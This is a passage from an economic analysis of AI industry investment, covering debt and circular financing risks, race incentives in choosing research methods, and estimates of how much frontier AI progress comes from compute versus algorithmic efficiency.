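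The BIS used the same model in its annual report to compare two outcomes. In one, AI brings in all the revenue firms hoped for. In the other, its productivity is half what they expected and some of the financing collapses. The report considers total commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. As competition pushes spending up, the sector's surplus shrinks, and in the second outcome it can become negative. This surplus is revenue minus investment and debt payments, so it excludes any benefit to users beyond the price they pay, as well as any harm to people living near data centers.

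### What debt adds

In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the race for dominant positions causes the over-investment, while debt makes a crash more likely and more damaging. If revenue disappoints, firms that have borrowed heavily must sell equipment to repay their lenders. AI chips have few other uses, so the most likely buyers are other AI companies, which have the same problem. Prices therefore fall, which hurts other borrowers, and the losses grow with the amount of debt.

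Circular financing can spread the trouble further. In a typical deal, a chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, which promises to buy the investor's chips or computing services. Nvidia said in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to buy millions of Nvidia chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia", according to the Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026).

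When a supplier invests in a developer that buys its compute, the developer can buy more than it could otherwise afford. But if the developer fails, the supplier loses both an investment and a customer. Rungcharoenkitkul found that one firm's failure could spread to others this way, especially where the financial ties run through a few companies. These stakes might also slightly weaken competition, because a company that owns part of a competitor has less reason to take its customers.

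The BIS has grown more worried as borrowing has increased. In the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees considered the risks to financial stability moderate. By June the bank was comparing AI with the canal and railway manias of the 19th century and the dotcom boom of the 1990s, which all began with a real breakthrough, attracted more money than the returns justified, and ended in recession. Because the comparison includes only booms that ended badly, it can't be used to estimate how often large investment booms do.

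AI spending looks worse than railway spending in one respect. Later generations could use the railways long after the original investors had lost their money, but most of the cost of an AI site is equipment that will be out of date within years.

Lenders became much more careful in autumn 2026. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. CoreWeave, which rents AI computing to companies such as Meta and OpenAI, was among the first affected. In June, Applied Digital, a developer building a data center for CoreWeave, could borrow at 7%, down from 10% the previous November, according to Stan's *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (2026). CoreWeave issued its own bonds that month with a yearly return of 9.675%. By mid-October, investors wanted about 15% to hold them, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond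 Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

CoreWeave is particularly vulnerable because it signs leases of 15 years or more and rents out the capacity for shorter periods. If customers don't renew, it must still pay the rent. The largest companies are also under some strain. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

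In October, SpaceX, Oracle and the chipmaker Broadcom, among others, still sought to borrow more than $150 billion in about a week, according to Dong's *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债*. Much of it was to come from private lenders or through separate companies set up to own the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh warned that such arrangements can hide how much a company owes.

Expensive credit may reduce over-investment, but it mostly affects the weaker firms. In the simple contest, losing one of the five competitors would reduce total spending only from $240 billion to $225 billion, because the remaining four would each spend more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded from Anthropic's deals that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on frontier developers. It was published before the worst of the autumn's financing trouble, but that trouble affected the companies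 that build and rent out data centers more than the giants that pay for much of the compute.

### The case that the spending is justified

Only about 1% of North American data center capacity is vacant, and tenants have already leased 92% of what is under construction in the United States, according to figures from the property company JLL that Gao reported in July. During the dotcom boom, by contrast, telecom companies laid a great deal of cable that nobody used for years.

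Low vacancy is good evidence that companies aren't building more data centers than tenants will lease, but it can't show whether rivals are building too much. Many of the tenants are AI developers and cloud companies, so a signed lease may itself be part of the race. A lease also doesn't show how heavily the tenant will use the chips. Bazilian (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, listed utilization among the signals still unresolved at the end of July.

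Revenue is more persuasive evidence of demand. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew 48%. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Some of this demand comes from AI developers spending their investors' money, and the BIS found that circular deals make up a sizeable share of companies' expected future revenue. Still, growth this fast would be hard to explain without many customers who want the product.

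Strong demand makes a bubble less likely, but it doesn't rule out over-investment. The five rivals in the earlier example had real customers and forecast their revenue correctly, but they spent more than three times the amount that would have maximized their combined profit. Together they made $36 billion, when they could have made $100 billion by spending less.

Pat Tschosik, an investment strategist at the research firm NDR, disputes that AI equipment loses its value so quickly. Tschosik told Yicai that chips too slow for training can still run inference, where speed matters less, and that a market for used chips already exists. This would make the forced sales in Rungcharoenkitkul's model less damaging if demand for inference held up while demand for training fell. Tschosik still expects a correction in data centers before inference demand is strong enough to take over.

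The best argument for the spending is that developers collect only part of the value they create. When an AI system helps an engineer finish a day's work in an hour, the engineer's employer may pay a few dollars and keep the rest of the gain. Caixin Global argues that AI investment tends to be too low, since companies ignore benefits that go to others. However, it also points to signs of a bubble in the United States, where investors have been willing to fund huge losses in the hope of breakthroughs.

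Nobody has measured these benefits well enough to settle the question. The BIS reports that AI often saves people 20% to 50% of their time on particular tasks, but that most estimates of its effect on a whole economy's productivity are below one percentage point a year. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one, a gain of half a percentage point a year would be worth $150 billion in the first year and about $750 billion a year by the fifth. The five largest spenders are investing close to $750 billion annually. But their spending probably wouldn't account for all of the gain, and future chips will need replacing too.

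*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that current AI investment implies between 5 and 58 percentage points of additional growth in total by 2030. This range is too wide to show whether the investment is efficient. The method also uses investment to infer what AI will produce, which is less reliable if companies are spending partly to take business from each other.

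The argument that developers don't collect all the benefits of their compute is stronger for inference than for research. More inference capacity lets more people use AI and benefit from it directly. Research can benefit everyone when developers share what they learn, but rivals that keep their methods secret may use a great deal of compute to make the same discoveries separately. If competition is causing over-investment, it is probably mainly in research, which accounts for about half of OpenAI's compute.

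## Does a race favour the fastest method over better ones?

Competition can change which methods developers choose as well as how much they spend. If the first company to build a general system would keep most of the market, a method expected to produce a better system four years later might be worth nothing to a company whose rivals won't wait. Developers could then choose the wrong method even if they spent the right amount in total.

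### A choice between two methods

Suppose that a developer has enough staff and money to work on only one of two methods. The fast method is predictable. It takes two years and leads to a product that earns $10 billion a year, after running costs. The slow method takes six years, but its product is better and cheaper to run, so it earns $20 billion a year. If the developer discounts future income by 10% a year, a permanent income of $10 billion a year is worth $100 billion when it begins, and one of $20 billion is worth $200 billion. In today's money, the two methods are worth

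fast method: 100/1.1^2 = $83 billion

slow method: 200/1.1^6 = $113 billion

A developer without rivals would therefore wait for the slow method, as long as its chance of success was above about 73%.

Now suppose two developers face the same choice, and each has an even chance of winning the market if they finish together. The table shows what one of them can expect to earn, in billions of today's dollars, under two assumptions about the prize.

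| Its own method | Its rival's method | First to finish keeps every customer | Every customer switches to the better product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 41 | 41 |
| Slow | Fast | 0 | 113 |
| Fast | Slow | 83 | 26 |
| Slow | Slow | 56 | 56 |

If the first developer to finish keeps every customer, the fast method pays more whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore choose it and expect $41 billion each, although they could have expected $56 billion each if both had chosen the slow method. The slow method pays more, whatever the rival does, if every customer switches to the better product, because finishing first is then worth only four years of income.

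In practice, some customers would switch and others would stay. With these numbers, both developers choose the fast method if fewer than about 37% of customers would switch, and both choose the slow one if more than about 46% would. In between, they choose different methods. A race therefore favours the fast method only if a better product would have trouble winning customers from an earlier one.

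### Similar projects

Even when every customer would switch, the rivals don't make the best choice. If one of them took the fast method, customers would have something to use while they waited for the better product, and the two developers would together earn $139 billion instead of $113 billion. But the developer that took the fast method would earn $30 billion less, while its rival would earn $56 billion more.

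*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) finds a similar problem in a more general model. Two firms work on the same problem, society benefits only from the better of their two results, and the winner takes the whole reward. Similar projects tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual ones cost more. The firms choose projects that are too similar, because a firm that tries something different mostly helps its rival.

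Suppose two firms are competing for a prize, and the usual approach has a 50% chance of working, either for both firms or for neither. An unusual approach has an independent 30% chance. If both firms take the usual approach, each has a 25% chance of winning. If one switches, the chance that at least one firm succeeds rises from 50% to 65%. However, the switching firm's chance of winning falls to 22.5% (assuming even odds when both succeed), while its rival's rises to 42.5%, so neither firm switches.

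This result depends on the unusual approach being more expensive or less likely to work. If its chance of success were 40%, a firm would switch without encouragement. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society has an inherent preference for similar projects.

Dasgupta and Maskin also found that competition often leads firms to take too much risk, which doesn't fit well with the idea that races favour safe methods. When only the best result wins, a firm is no worse off with a terrible result than with a narrow defeat, so it has reason to take risks for a chance at an exceptional one. A developer that is far behind might therefore prefer a method with a small chance of success to a late copy of the leader's method.

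### Quick projects and crowded fields

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, found that firms race toward easy projects even when harder ones are more valuable. They also found a different distortion, in which firms choose difficult inventions because they can keep more of the value.

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, used the example of a vaccine and a drug for the same disease to explain why firms race toward easy projects. The vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first, and the drug is worth 6 if it does. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because the first has already helped many patients. Starting with the vaccine therefore produces a total of 13, compared with 11 for starting with the drug. A single firm would collect both payments, so it would care about the order. A firm with many rivals can expect only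 a small share of the second payment, so it concentrates on winning the first and favours the project that is easier to finish, even if that is the drug.

The number of rivals affects whether a firm gains by choosing the faster project. Suppose a firm working alone would need a year on average to find the vaccine and six months to find the drug, and that it discounts future income by 10% a year. Under the condition Bryan and colleagues derived, if two firms both started with the vaccine, neither would gain by switching to the drug, but if three did, any one of them would.

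Bryan and colleagues also estimated how much this mattered in the first half of 2020, when companies were choosing which Covid-19 projects to work on. In the best allocation, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines. But most of the gap arose because firms could not collect the full value of a vaccine. When the researchers assumed that firms could collect it all, only a small part of the gap remained, so the race itself had a fairly modest effect.

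Races can also make researchers less careful with the projects they choose. *Competition and Quality in Science*, which uses data from structural biology, found that scientists did poorer work on more competitive projects.

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) studies crowding into "hot" research areas, meaning those with the highest expected return on research effort. For example, suppose two teams can each work on one of two problems, one worth $200 million to solve and the other $100 million. One team working alone has a 37.5% chance of solving either problem, and two teams working on the same problem have a 50% chance between them. If both work on the larger problem, their work has an expected value of $100 million. If they take one each, it is $112.5 million. But the second team expects $50 million from joining the first and only $37.5 million from working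 on the smaller problem, so it chooses the larger one too. Half of its expected $50 million comes from reducing the first team's chance of winning.

Patents don't correct this, because they reward solutions and nobody owns an unsolved problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculated that the best allocation of researchers could be worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one when researchers stay in one field. The losses can be much larger when researchers move from one problem to the next.

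In this model, the hot area is the best place for the first team. If scaling is AI's hot area, the model implies that too many developers are scaling, but it gives no reason to think another method would be better. Bryan and Lemus's result is more worrying on that point, because every firm in their model can end up working on the wrong project.

### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

A method can also win because people started using it early. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose one method is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with each adoption, while another starts at 8 but gains 2. The first user chooses the first method, which is worth 11 to the next user, while the other is still worth 8. Nobody chooses the second method, although it would have been better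 from the fourth user onward if everyone had chosen it.

Arthur found that small, random events can decide which technology wins, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to reverse the outcome. Lock-in requires only that each user ignores how their adoption benefits later users, so it can happen without a race. A single developer that expected to stay in the market for a long time could accept the early losses on the second method, because it would collect the later gains.

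Much of the improvement in AI comes from chips and software. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had developed most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the calculations badly. GPUs, developed for graphics and video games, were much better at them. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

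GPUs can now hold back newer ideas that run poorly on them. Hooker gave the example of capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. She reported that a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and that it made economic sense only if it would be used for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore design for methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could entrench transformers, the design behind most current language models, at the expense of alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps.

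But researchers can design for more than existing chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware still in development, which would also give chipmakers a reason to produce it. The largest developers could easily afford the chip costs Hooker gives, even if those have since risen several-fold. The two- or three-year wait may be a greater obstacle for a developer that fears falling behind. Neural networks eventually succeeded after decades of poor hardware, so unsuitable chips can delay a method without ending it.

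### Why scaling is easier to finance

Investors who want predictable returns also have reason to prefer scaling. Scaling laws let developers forecast a model's error, though not its revenue. Open-ended research offers no comparable forecast, since nobody can predict when it will produce a new idea.

Predictability matters most to lenders, because they don't share in an unexpected success. Suppose one project reliably returns $1.20 for every dollar invested, while another has a one-in-five chance of returning $10 and otherwise returns nothing. The second returns $2 on average, so an investor who owned shares in many such projects would prefer it. A lender to projects of the second kind would lose everything four times out of five, and would have to charge 400% interest to break even. If a borrower fails, lenders can also sell its chips, though perhaps for much less than they cost, while half-finished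 research is hard to sell.

A monopolist that needed to borrow would face the same difficulty. But rivalry makes developers want to spend more, and a developer that can't pay for the extra spending from its own income must persuade someone else to fund it. Competition can therefore strengthen a preference for predictable methods that it didn't create.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted AI papers by topic and measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were. On most of their measures, the variety of topics rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than equal-sized samples of other papers. They concentrated on areas such as language, computer vision and the computing infrastructure for deep learning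 (neural networks with many layers), and covered other AI methods less.

Commercial rivalry is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Klinger and colleagues found that the organizations with the narrowest research, after allowing for how much each published, included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, although these estimates were imprecise. University researchers also compete to be first. Dasgupta and Maskin thought their result applied to academics too, and complained that "they work on projects which are far too similar".

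A larger and more recent study also casts doubt on commercial competition as the main cause. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the words and technical terms in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers became more alike at an almost constant rate, which the researchers attributed to the field concentrating on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. The trend began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021, whereas it should have accelerated after 2022 if the race that followed ChatGPT had caused it.

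These figures cover all of computer science, so they could reflect AI's growing share of the field even if research within AI stayed just as varied. Published papers also leave out work that companies keep secret, so a developer could have abandoned unusual projects, or started new ones, without affecting either study.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines the models that developers release, using data from LM Arena, where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The paper first builds a theoretical model in which each developer tries to win as many comparisons as possible by dividing its investment among abilities such as mathematics and coding. Developers that are equally good at turning investment into each ability can end up with matching models, while those with different strengths may specialize.

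In the data, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. When a developer trailed the best rival by an extra 10 points in a category, its next models tended to gain 4.8 points more there.

Some differences persisted, however. Raman and colleagues looked at 104 combinations of developer and category, adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. In 29 of them, the developer was either stronger than expected in every quarter or weaker than expected in every quarter. Differences between developers' profiles grew at first and later shrank.

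The leaderboard results measure what models can do, so they are weak evidence about how developers build them. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, two developers have very different ways of turning investment into ability but produce models with almost identical profiles. Developers could also all scale the same kind of model and still get different strengths by using different data. Raman and colleagues did not establish that competition on leaderboards caused the convergence.

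### Why rivals might choose different methods

A developer that copies its rivals has to share the market with them. In the earlier example with a 50% approach and a 30% approach, two firms that succeeded together each had an even chance of winning the whole prize. If they instead cut prices until neither made a profit, the 50% approach would earn them nothing. Either firm would then do better by switching to the 30% approach, which has a 15% chance of being the only success.

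Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, reached a similar conclusion in a more general model. Mergers reduced the variety of research projects, while more intense competition increased variety and reduced duplication. This conflicts with Dasgupta and Maskin's conclusion mainly because the two models rest on different assumptions about competition and its rewards. As AI models become closer substitutes, developers should have more reason to look for something their rivals don't have.

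There is also some evidence that customers are willing to switch developers. Raman and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to models from many developers. Between January 2025 and August 2026, its traffic spread out, and the effective number of developers sharing it rose 2.7-fold. Such switching favours the slow method in the two-method example. But OpenRouter's users can change models more easily than a company that has built its software around one developer, so the whole market may be less contestable than OpenRouter is.

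Some investors are willing to back unusual approaches. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised $3 billion by November 2025 while disclosing little about its methods. That sum is less than half a percent of what the five largest spenders were expected to invest in 2026.

The largest developers can also work on several methods at once. Klinger and colleagues found that organizations that published more AI papers tended to cover a wider range of topics. A large developer can learn from its own failures, whereas separate firms may repeat one another's. Akcigit and Liu point out in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* that firms have a reason to hide dead ends, because they benefit when competitors waste time on them.

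A race can still favour the fast method when developers can afford both. Suppose the developers in the first example can sell the fast product while they work on the slow one. For a monopolist, the slow method would add $10 billion a year from year six, which is worth $56 billion today. If two rivals each have an even chance of winning the market permanently in year two, the slow method is worth only $28 billion to each. If the slow research cost $40 billion, a monopolist would therefore fund it, but neither rival would.

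If all customers would switch to the better product, the slow method would be worth $85 billion to a rival that pursued it alone and $56 billion to each rival if both did. A monopolist would gain less than the lone rival because the better product would replace one it already sells. Competition would then give developers at least as much reason as a monopolist has to keep working on the slow method.

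## How much of AI progress comes from compute?

Published figures imply that compute accounts for anywhere from about half to nearly all of AI progress at the frontier. Developers have raised their training compute about fivefold a year, but they have also learned to get more out of each operation. If compute accounts for nearly all of the progress, a developer that refused to scale would have fallen years behind, but a slower and cheaper route may have been available if better methods account for much of it.

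### Separating compute from efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Researchers express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method takes 10^23 operations to reach a certain test score and the new one takes 10^22, the gain is tenfold.

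A model's effective compute is the training compute the old method would have needed for the same result. It equals the model's actual training compute multiplied by the new method's efficiency gain. A developer that triples its compute and adopts a method with a twofold gain has six times the effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, researchers use logarithms to divide the credit and attribute log 3/log 6, or 61%, of the increase to compute.

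Compute and methods improve together, and hardly anyone trains an old design on a new compute budget, so researchers have to estimate how it would have performed. Most also count better training data as an efficiency gain, even if the algorithm stays the same.

### The best models of 2023 and 2025

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They collected each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and calculated its training compute from its parameters and tokens. They then fitted the formula

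log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, after correcting for guessing, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 30% to about 49%. The period term captures improvements that developers shared, the developer term captures a company's own advantage, and the remainder captures what is specific to one model.

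Each term can be converted into an equivalent change in compute. Models from the last nine months of the data scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first year with the same compute and a similar developer. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79, the log-odds gain per tenfold increase in compute, gives 0.88, so the shared efficiency gain was 10^0.88, or about 7.5-fold. Differences between developers were far larger: the most efficient got up to 61 times as much from their compute as small developers did. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

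To study the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best-scoring models in the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%). In log-odds, the score rose by 2.5. Extra compute added 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer's advantage 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, the basis for the paper's headline figure of 80% to 90%. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only about a third of the differences in scores.

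The frontier result depends heavily on a roughly 5,000-fold difference in compute between those two models. At fivefold growth a year, that increase would take more than five years, but the data cover only two and a half. One reason is that Llama 2 was not at the frontier of compute. Google's PaLM had used about three times as much in 2022, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 before Llama 2. Another is that OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the researchers used an outside estimate that they consider very uncertain. When they left out all models with such estimates, compute was still the largest factor.

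Compute's share looks much smaller if compute grows at its ordinary rate of fivefold a year. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so compute would increase 13-fold between them. With a 7.5-fold efficiency gain, compute would account for about 56% of the growth in effective compute.

### Why efficiency matters more below the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. The compute required fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

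This contrast with the frontier comes partly from the choice of models to compare. A frontier developer that finds a more efficient method usually keeps using all its chips and gets a better model, while a developer that wants a cheap model uses the method to cut compute. The highest-scoring models therefore tend to be ones that used a lot of compute, while the smallest models that pass a given threshold tend to be unusually efficient.

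Small models can also learn from large ones through distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an older model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Minitron is likewise a cut-down version of a larger Nvidia model. Some of the apparent efficiency below the frontier therefore depends on somebody having trained a large model first, and doesn't show that the large model could have been trained with much less compute.

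### Gains that grow with compute

A paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

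Most of the tested changes gave less than a twofold gain in efficiency. Together, they made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for changes they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

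They found a likely explanation for the rest when they trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer's error fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage over the LSTM grew from about eightfold at one level of error to 29-fold at a lower one. The curves imply a 352-fold advantage at the amount of compute used for a typical notable model in 2023. Chinchilla's recipe for dividing compute between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and its value also increases as models grow. All the other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on compute account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

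The experiments used models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, far smaller than the models they are meant to explain. The LSTM runs took less than 10^17 operations. The 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which is more than 100,000 times as large but only about 2% of what Chinchilla used. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction. But researchers have spent years learning to train transformers well and much less time scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

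The experiments also left out changes in training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in public datasets. GPT-2 learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, about 9 billion tokens in all, while newer datasets draw on the whole internet and use trained filters to select useful text. Patel and Han attribute most pretraining progress to data in their title, but they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates the gain from algorithms alone at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

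If an invention's value grows with compute, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit for progress between them. Suppose a new design improves efficiency tenfold at 10^20 operations and 100-fold at 10^24. If a developer using this design raises its budget from 10^20 to 10^24 operations, its efficiency improves another tenfold without any new discovery. That gain requires both the design and the compute, so an analyst could credit it to either one.

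The regression by Mertens and colleagues gives weak evidence of the same pattern, in which the efficiency gain grows with compute. Its coefficients imply a shared efficiency gain of about 50-fold among 61 larger models from major developers, but less than twofold among the 61 smaller ones. Both estimates are imprecise.

It would also mean that a large developer gains more than a small one from the same published idea. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with 10^16 operations, algorithmic progress may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than chips improved over a decade.

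### Benchmark scores and falling prices

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To isolate the effect of compute, the paper compares models within each of three Llama generations, since models in the same generation shared a training recipe. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in compute.

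Excluding the effect of compute, frontier models still improved by 0.297 units a year, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year. Fivefold growth in compute would add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. By these figures, compute accounts for just under half of frontier progress.

However, the plausible range runs from no efficiency gain to a 50-fold gain a year. The newest Llama generation alone implied a 20-fold gain, and the researchers could not explain why. They also assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

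Estimates based on the most compute-efficient models are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. A weighted average of the trends put algorithmic progress at about 60-fold a year, although the median trend was 16-fold.

The price of running a model has also fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests fell by a factor of 13 each year. In January 2025, one OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

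Competition may explain some of that decline. Prices fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a given score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until others catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove this effect by looking only at open models, which many companies can offer, and then adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. That left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

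| Source | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training compute for the same error, relative to an LSTM | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute for the same test score, averaged across developers | about 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for the same capability, among frontier models | about 6-fold |
| MIRI | Training compute of the most economical models | about 60-fold |
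| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models, leaving out cheaper chips | about 3-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price for the same test score | 13-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The average developer improves more slowly than the one that has just set an efficiency record. Distillation and training data chosen to suit a test can raise scores without making a model much better at predicting ordinary text, so estimates based on test scores tend to be higher. Estimates based on prices also reflect chips and profit margins. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that even estimates that agree on three- or fourfold progress a year may measure different things, since some concern training a model and others concern running one.

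In Epoch AI's February 2026 essay, Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold. He added that his answer might change from day to day.

### What changed after early 2025

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work out their answers, because they had no data on that extra compute. When they added ten such models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, although compute was still the largest factor.

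The most capable models are now reasoning models. Epoch AI found that its capability index rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. In another analysis, it found that reasoning improved performance on some tests as much as the transformer did.

GPT-5 is the clearest exception to the idea that better frontier models need more training compute. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was far more capable on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI had used a smaller model and concentrated on reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs.

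GPT-5 took less compute to train, but running it used up some of the savings because reasoning models produce far more tokens per answer. The number of tokens needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, however. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a difficult mathematics test in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December.

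Developers' total use of compute continued to rise. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (December 2026) puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. The later evidence weakens the link between progress and ever-larger training runs, but it doesn't include a frontier developer that has stopped scaling altogether.

### Was scaling necessary?

A decomposition like that of Mertens and colleagues attributes differences between models to whichever inputs varied. If all developers had kept their compute constant since 2020, every difference between their models would have come from methods and data, and the same regression would have found no role for compute. Developers instead raised their compute budgets quickly and hired researchers to find methods that worked well at that scale. The data can't show what those researchers would have found if they had spent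 the same years trying to use less compute.

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. By this rough calculation, each year of actual progress might have taken about two years if compute had been frozen and efficiency had still improved sixfold a year.

But much of the efficiency gain might disappear if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Gundlach's results as efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. If a developer with frozen compute got only the lower rate, progress that took one year would have taken about six.

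In both cases, scaling is the faster route but not the only one, as long as researchers don't run out of improvements. The historical estimates can't show whether they would run out, because no one has tried to reach the frontier on a fixed budget.

Rivals care so much about compute partly because a larger cluster helps only its owner, whereas an improvement that every developer soon adopts doesn't change who is ahead. Compute could therefore largely determine which developer leads, even if better methods produced half of the field's progress. Secret methods complicate this, since Mertens and colleagues found lasting differences between companies, but those differences contributed little to the gain at the frontier.

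### Do the experiments need large compute?

A patient developer would also need to discover better methods without a large cluster. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, which suggests that discovery is expensive. But developers under pressure to publish results or release models may run many experiments at once to save time, so OpenAI could have spent much more than it needed to.

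The best reason to think large experiments are necessary is that small ones can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. Small experiments can also make a good idea look bad. Training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so a laboratory with only small models might have given up on the idea.

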